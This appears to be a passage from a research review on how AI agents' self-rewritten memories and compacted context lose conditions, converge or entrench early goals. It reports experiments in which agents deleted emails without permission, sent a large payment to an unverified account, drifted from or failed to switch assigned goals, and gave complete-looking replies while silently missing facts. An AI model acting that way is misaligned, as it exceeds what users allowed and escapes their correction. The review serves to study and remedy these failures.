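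Finally, the agent can act on a note in a way that makes it true. Suppose an early note recommends a particular database, and the agent moves the whole project to it. Later sessions will find that database throughout the project, which is real evidence rather than a repetition of the note. In the averaging model, this might shift e from 8 to 2, which moves the limit from 6.8 to 2.8. The outcome would then be the same even if the note disappeared.

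This kind of entrenchment requires a change that outlasts the note that led to it. If the world keeps changing to match the current notes, both will slowly move to the model's default. A finished migration can last because undoing it takes work, and the later notes may contain no reason to do that work.

### What would happen to a goal in the notes

Suppose an agent records a goal in its first session to move billing to a new provider by 30 June because the old one is closing. The goal could fade, stay or grow. These invented notes show what each outcome might look like.

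| Outcome | Notes after 10 sessions | Notes after 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Washed out | "The billing move is a priority." | "Keep systems reliable and up to date." |
| Kept | The original sentence | The original sentence, or a record that the move is complete |
| Amplified | "Put the move to the new provider before other work." | "Always move systems to the new provider, without waiting for approval." |

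The goal should disappear from the notes if the agent rewrites them in place, later work gives it no reason to return to the goal, and the model wouldn't write something similar by default. The notes would probably lose the date and the reason first. The goal would then become a general heading before it disappeared, much as the viewpoints in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains became headings.

*KEEPER* (2026) tracks wrong claims through repeated rewriting and separates those that persist, those that return after a correction, and those that disappear without one. In an agent's notes, a washed-out goal disappears without a correction, whereas a cancelled goal should leave a line saying who cancelled it. If a goal returns after the agent has recorded its cancellation, the agent is probably rebuilding it from another source, such as old transcripts.

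A goal should stay in the notes if the agent copies it verbatim or if new work keeps renewing it, for instance because the user mentions the deadline every week. But finding a goal in late notes doesn't prove that the agent kept it. The model might write "keep systems reliable" in any engineer's notes. To test this, researchers could give some agents this goal, some a different one and some none at all. If all the agents' notes end up with the same goal, they have lost the starting goals and converged on one the model tends to write.

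A goal can grow through feedback, as in the threshold rule, when each action taken toward the goal adds a note supporting it. It can also grow because a rewrite leaves something out. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After repeated summarizing, the notes record that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) make the second route precise by comparing the situations where an instruction is appropriate with those that the note about it covers. In one of their examples, a user says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a routine clean-up, and the agent writes down that it should not ask for confirmation before acting. If acting without confirmation is right for 30% of later tasks, an agent that follows this note exactly will be wrong on the other 70%. Losing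 a condition is a form of forgetting, but it makes the goal stronger. The pull toward a moderate tone therefore doesn't guarantee that goals will become moderate too.

Tentative memories can similarly become definite. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that repeated consolidation increasingly changed whether an event was recorded as uncertain, planned or already done. "We may move payroll too" could become "we will move payroll", which would commit the agent to more work. If it became "payroll has moved", the agent would stop pursuing the goal without having achieved it.

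Reading the notes won't reveal every change. Liang and colleagues distinguish notes that are too broad from agents that apply a sufficiently narrow note too broadly. In the second case, the agent pursues a broader goal even though the note's wording stays the same. An agent may also copy another agent's lapse from shared context, as *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found in simulated stock trading. A transcript from a session that went wrong could therefore make an agent follow its goal less closely, even if the notes still state that goal correctly.

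### Polite notes can contain harmful goals

Rewriting can make an agent's notes less toxic without making them safer. Toxicity fell to almost nothing in the chains of Perez and colleagues, but a toxicity score measures how a text sounds. Suppose an angry user tells an agent never to let those idiots in accounting see the figures. A rewrite might turn this into "Restrict accounting's access to the figures," which drops the insult but makes the instruction to hide the figures clearer.

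A harmful goal can also arise without a hostile source. In the clean-up example, the user made a reasonable request and the agent wrote a polite note, yet in a simulation the agent later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. A filter for malicious content would have found nothing to remove. Liang and colleagues found that even ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict unsafe actions. A better test is to give the agent its notes and a task where the goal should not apply, and see what it does.

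## What happened when agents rewrote their memories

Most experiments with agents that rewrite their memories measure how well the agents do their tasks afterwards. A falling score shows degradation, but not forgetting (the first entries lose their influence), concentration (different agents end up with similar notes) or entrenchment (an early mistake keeps steering the agent), each of which needs a different comparison.

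### Lessons that help at first and then hurt

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons from records of solved tasks and revise the lessons as more records came in. The agents did simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and app tasks (AppWorld). The researchers also built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles in which a solver must work out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A program generates puzzles of six types, so the researchers know each puzzle's type and correct solution.

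The lessons often helped at first. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below its score without memory. In WebShop, the same model succeeded in 64% of test tasks with lessons from 8 examples, but in only 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. A single bad lesson can do a lot of damage. Deleting one that kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now" raised its success rate.

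The best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The agent updated its lessons after each puzzle, while it could see the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the detailed results this is roughly the share it still solved.) When the agent instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after it refreshed them 50 times.

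Choosing puzzles that the model has already solved can exaggerate the drop, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next attempt. A larger repeat of the experiment avoids most of this problem. It used 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy across those attempts was 58.5%. With lessons, its accuracy was 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth. The selection can't explain the difference between the two passes, so repeated updating probably caused harm.

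The repeat also hints that failures became concentrated on the same puzzles. After the first pass, ten separate runs together solved only 22 of the 33 puzzles, although average accuracy had hardly changed. They must therefore have solved those 22 about 83% of the time, and they never solved the other 11. Some loss was to be expected, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve without memory. But the result also suggests that the lessons led different runs to the same failures. Comparing the text of the ten memories would show whether the lessons had become similar.

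### The same records on different schedules

In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues gave agents identical records and varied only how the records were presented. Agents did best when they wrote lessons for each type of task separately, worse when they wrote lessons from all the records together, and worst when the records came in batches. Agents that updated in batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than those that used all the records at once. Performance declined faster when batches mixed several types of task.

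The researchers suggest that early lessons anchor later ones, which would be a form of entrenchment. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an agent that sees only a few records at a time may write worse lessons for other reasons. A direct test would feed the same batches to several agents in different orders and check whether the final lessons depend on which batch came first.

A good starting memory didn't protect the agents either. GPT-5.4 wrote a set of ALFWorld lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then kept updating them from the same records. Three different models that used the lessons did worse and worse. This fits the averaging model's prediction for what happens when a new model takes over the lessons, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would have made its own lessons worse by updating them.

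Newer models that had full control over their memories also declined from their best scores on ARC-AGI Stream:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The paper describes all four models as falling to or below their scores without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, which makes any later score look like a decline. Every figure is a multiple of two points, as it would be with 50 test puzzles, so GPT-5.5's initial gain may be a single puzzle. The 22-point drops are harder to explain by chance.

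### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three types of failure. In the first, the agent combines experiences that don't belong together. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the study, quotes a lesson for puzzles about objects inside a frame. The lesson is to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour, but these steps come from two other types of puzzle. When the agent didn't have to write lessons and could keep raw examples, it took 568 puzzles to store examples of all six types. An agent that must write a lesson after every eight puzzles has to group them long before then.

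The second failure is interference, in which a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. One ScienceWorld lesson was that a lighter, a fire or an oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, but many of the tasks require cooling. On a sequence of 15 tasks, an agent that merged its lessons across tasks finished 203 points behind one that wrote fresh lessons for each task. A language model judged the entries and found that the rate of overgeneralized lessons was about five times as high in the merged memory as in the fresh lessons.

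The third is overfitting. After many updates on puzzles of a single type, agents still solved exact repeats but failed on slight variations. The web page's example is a lesson GPT-5-mini wrote for recolouring the largest object in a grid. The first version mentions "max size", but after 50 rounds the lesson refers only to the maximum of some "numeric attribute", so the solver can't tell what to measure. The lesson became vaguer, so this looks more like a lost condition than overfitting.

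Zhang argues that each update pulls the notes toward what the model expects a good lesson to look like, an argument close to the Bayesian account of transmission chains. One entry advises copying the grid before changing it, a tip that would suit almost any program. Such examples suggest that Zhang may be right, but nobody in this study compared the late lessons with lessons the same model writes without seeing any records. Scores could also fall because lessons go wrong in many different directions.

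### How much of the damage comes from rewriting

To find out which part of the update lowers accuracy, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its memory. The table below gives its accuracy on ARC-AGI Stream after 400 steps. The model received one new record per step and had to update its memory each time, except in the last row, where it kept the records unchanged.

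| What happened at each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The agent could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only append lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It could append and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only append lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| It kept raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging single component, but the table supports this only weakly. Banning edits while still allowing deletions raises accuracy by 20.8 points. Hiding the old lessons from an agent that only appends raises it by 20.0 points, so reading old lessons while writing new ones seems to do about as much harm as editing the old ones.

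Appending therefore doesn't break the loop, because the old entries still influence what the agent writes next. When the old lessons are hidden, each new lesson is a single rewrite of a raw record, so there is no chain of rewrites. Even then, that first rewrite left accuracy 6.6 points lower than with the raw records.

The 14-point gain from allowing deletion shows that an agent does better when it can remove bad lessons than when it has to keep them all. A growing store can therefore hurt performance even if its existing entries never change. The extra length probably isn't the main problem. In a separate check, the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), and accuracy changed by less than four points.

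### A store that shrank in one step

An agent can also lose most of its notes in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked on AppWorld tasks and rewrote all its notes after each step, using a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The paper calls this context collapse.

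Without any notes, the agent's accuracy was 63.7%. The long notes had therefore added only 3 points, and with the short notes the agent scored 6.6 points lower than with none. The 122-token notes may have been misleading as well as incomplete, but with only one reported collapse, we can't rule out chance. The model was probably DeepSeek-V3.1, because the paper elsewhere reports the same score for it without notes.

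In the collapse, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, less than 1% of their length, after they had grown long over 60 steps. Gradual convergence would look very different. If each rewrite had removed a steady 2% of the notes, the same reduction would have taken about 250 steps, and the first 60 would have given plenty of warning.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of wiping out nearly all of an agent's notes, and the notes don't grow back. After fifty rewrites, about 64% of agents will have lost their notes. The average length over many agents will have fallen smoothly, even though each of those agents lost its notes in a single rewrite. An attractor fitted to the averages would not show these collapses.

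A collapse is a drastic kind of forgetting because it removes most of what distinguished the notes, but it is evidence of concentration only if different agents collapse to similar text. It may not be permanent, since the agent can start collecting notes again. Rejecting any rewrite that is much shorter than the previous version may be enough to prevent collapses, but it wouldn't prevent slow losses.

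Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy called ACE. It stores notes as separate items, each with counts of how often it has helped or harmed. A model suggests new items, and ordinary code adds them to the store, so no single model call can replace everything. The system also removes near-duplicates.

On average, ACE scored 10.6% higher than competing methods on agent tasks and 8.6% higher on financial tasks. These figures measure the whole system, including a separate step that analyses successes and errors, so they don't isolate the benefit of small edits.

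### What remains after fifty sessions

The tests so far mostly measured whether notes help an agent solve similar tasks. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) checked which facts remained in memory. Their benchmark, AgingBench, simulates an assistant over 50 sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. The scenarios include a research assistant, a lifestyle planner and a company knowledge base. Some facts change during the sessions and others stay the same, and the assistant could confuse them with similar facts about other people or projects.

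The results for six of the ten memory systems, with GPT-6 Luna as the model, show that different designs fail in different ways:

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (raw passages and a search) | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
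| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summaries | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidating memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The consolidating memory comes closest to forgetting in the strict sense. If 97% of the facts are gone, its notes can hardly depend on what those facts were. But it was also the best of the six at reporting current values, which suggests that its notes followed recent evidence, and facts that never changed had no new evidence to renew them.

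Naive RAG had the opposite problem. It kept every passage, but its searches increasingly returned the wrong ones, and it often gave an outdated value. An old fact can keep affecting answers because nobody removed it. This entrenchment is mild, since the correct value is still in the store and a better search could find it.

How much the rewriting systems lost also depended on the model. Self-managed notes lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o-mini but only 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5, so heavy loss isn't inevitable. Newer models don't always keep more, though. With consolidating memory, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%.

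Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the memory at session 30. Replacing Haiku 4.5, presumably with Haiku 5.5, raised the loss for a consolidating memory by 64 points, to roughly the level Haiku 5.5 reaches alone. This is good evidence for the prediction that notes move toward the current writer's default. The opposite replacement made little difference, perhaps because the new model couldn't recover facts that were already lost.

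Such losses are hard for users to notice. When the agent failed a task request, it usually gave a reply that looked complete, and it seldom asked the user for the missing fact. It was also less accurate when a request only implied the fact, such as a request to email "my gym", than when the researchers asked for the fact directly.

### Instructions lost in summaries

Agents also rewrite their memory within a single session. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the system replaces it with a summary and continues, a process called compaction. The summary has to preserve the task and any conditions the user attached to it.

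Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that reviewed an inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 sessions.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session where the summary left out the instruction, it also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may be why repeating the instruction didn't prevent all the deletions.

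To measure such losses more broadly, Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, a set of tests that insert conditions into long histories of chats, tool use and research. On average, only 17% of the conditions survived one compaction when each appeared once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. But with tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, around 90% survived. When GPT-5.4-mini compacted histories of 220,000 tokens, the survival rate ranged from 6.7% to 98%.

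Further compactions seem to remove more. According to the blog post *The Compaction Cliff* (2026), Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer found that the first compaction removed nearly half of an agent's safety-critical constraints and that only 10% remained after five. On average, each of the last four compactions therefore removed about a third of what was left. These losses didn't level off quickly, unlike the loss of details from the Riverside news story.

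An agent can lose rules without any effect on its task scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with long context windows to compact earlier barely changed their scores, although agents lost more rules as compactions accumulated. In real coding sessions, compaction removed instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, far more often than descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover the goal by rereading its files, but a rule that the user stated in the conversation may exist nowhere else.

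This matches the prediction that goals last in an agent's notes when the work keeps renewing them. The experiments show that conditions disappear, but they don't show that the summaries of different sessions become alike.

Prohibitions can lose their effect even without a summary. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compared instructions to do something with instructions not to do something, within one conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, while it followed the positive instructions every time. The paper's explanation is that a model's earlier replies contain examples of the positive behaviour, which reinforce it, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no example to imitate. Repeating the prohibition early enough restored compliance.

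### Goals that agents take over from earlier behaviour

Experiments on goal drift test whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal in its system prompt. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift*, the agent's goal was to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressured it to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models barely drifted.

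The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the correct goal. All the models received the same history, so a different one might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

In a harder version, the agents first had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognized the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. The effects of an earlier goal can thus remain after an agent has stopped pursuing it, as with the finished database migration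 in the illustrative model.

The clearest evidence of entrenchment comes from a test in which each model inherited its own history. The models spent 15 steps maximizing profit, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal over the next ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when it could reason before acting. Past behaviour outweighed a current instruction in some models, though ten steps can't show whether the effect is permanent.

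These agents kept their full histories instead of rewriting them, so the experiments show how a record can pass on a goal, but not what would happen to a goal over fifty versions of an agent's notes. The study of five compactions is closer to that situation, but it counts surviving constraints and doesn't compare agents that began with different goals. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a goal that disappears from the notes was replaced by the model's default or by some other early entry.

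### Preferences and mistakes that spread to new tasks

A stored preference can influence actions that have nothing to do with it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue. The agent could check the data quickly or comprehensively, and the memory could make it more likely to choose the quick check.

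The researchers measured how often an agent with memories chose a worse value for an important setting than it chose without memory. Across eight models, the rate was 38% to 83% with memories that expressed a strong preference and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they swapped the memories between scenarios so that the wording no longer matched the task, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

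The effect also appeared when three common memory systems decided what to store. They often recorded a preference without the situation it came from, so a habit in private life became a general instruction. Lessons in ScienceWorld became misleading in the same way, by losing a condition. Here, the loss strengthens the preference. But the memories weren't rewritten repeatedly, so the results don't show whether the preference would grow further, stay the same or fade.

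Agents also imitate their own stored solutions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled one in memory, the agent often produced a very similar answer. If the stored answer was wrong, the agent could repeat the error and store it again. Even an apparently correct solution could be a poor guide to the next task.

This loop could entrench a mistake, because each copy makes the agent more likely to find the mistake again. The reported result is degradation over time, which doesn't by itself demonstrate entrenchment. To demonstrate that, researchers would have to start some agents with the mistake and others without it, give both groups the same later tasks, and check whether the difference between the groups remains.

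### Which remedies have worked

Keeping raw records has the strongest support, but it isn't always best. In ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 54% without memory, 90% with all the raw records, and 79% with ACE. ACE reached 85% when it also had access to correct answers. In AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, ACE scored 74%, compared with 70% for the best set of records and 68% for no memory. The paper's summary somewhat favours raw records because it counts a rewriting method as beaten if any of several ways of using the records scored higher.

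Agents may also choose records by themselves. In ARC-AGI Stream, agents that could keep, delete or summarize examples mostly kept them, and did about twice as well as agents that had to summarize. Agents that could only keep or delete examples did as well as those that could also write lessons.

In long conversations, the difficulty is finding the right record. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Threader, which divides conversations by topic without rewriting them and combines several kinds of search. With GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Threader improved on the best competing system by about 7% on each of two benchmarks. Some of the competitors also searched raw text, so the gain can't come entirely from avoiding rewrites. Threader's topic-change detector was also trained partly on data from one of the benchmarks, which may have helped it there.

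*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction didn't consistently work better than an ordinary summary. An agent that has forgotten a rule may have no reason to look for it in the file.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by extracting the user's conditions, storing them separately from the summary, and attaching them to each compacted history. More than 90% of the conditions then survived, and models followed them 93% to 96% of the time. Telling the summarizer to preserve conditions worked much less well, and fewer than 40% survived in ordinary chats.

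| Remedy | Measured effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep raw records | 76.6% accuracy, against 43.2% with rewritten lessons (GPT-5.4, ARC-AGI Stream) | Searches can return old or competing entries |
| Append without deleting | 50.0%, against 43.2% in the same test | Old lessons still influence new ones |
| Make small edits to separate items | 10.6% average gain on agent tasks for ACE | The gain belongs to the whole system |
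| Select which entries to keep | 10-point average gain in three agents | The agent needs a reliable sign of quality |
| Store the user's conditions separately | Over 90% kept, against 17% on average without it | The test covered one compaction |

The 2025 version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports the gain from selection. Its agents added only some of their past solutions to memory and later deleted those that seemed unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues propose judging a stored solution by how well the agent does on later tasks that use it, which takes no extra work. This would catch many errors, but probably not the coding agent's note about the test server, because every session that succeeds without the server makes the note look useful.

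Filters that act when the agent reads its memory have had mixed results. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, harmful changes to settings fell from 50% to 33%, still above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate model that removed irrelevant memories worked perfectly on their own scenarios. On cases where relevance was less obvious, it let through about 10% of the irrelevant memories and discarded 39% of the relevant ones.

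Lam and colleagues recommend checking each new memory for consistency before the agent stores it, and setting rules that let old entries expire, but they report no experiment that measures the benefit. A consistency check could stop a sudden false claim from entering the notes. It could also make an early error harder to remove, if the agent rejects correct evidence because it contradicts the notes. Researchers could test for both effects by planting the same error in the first session or the thirtieth, with and without the check, and counting the sessions until it disappears.
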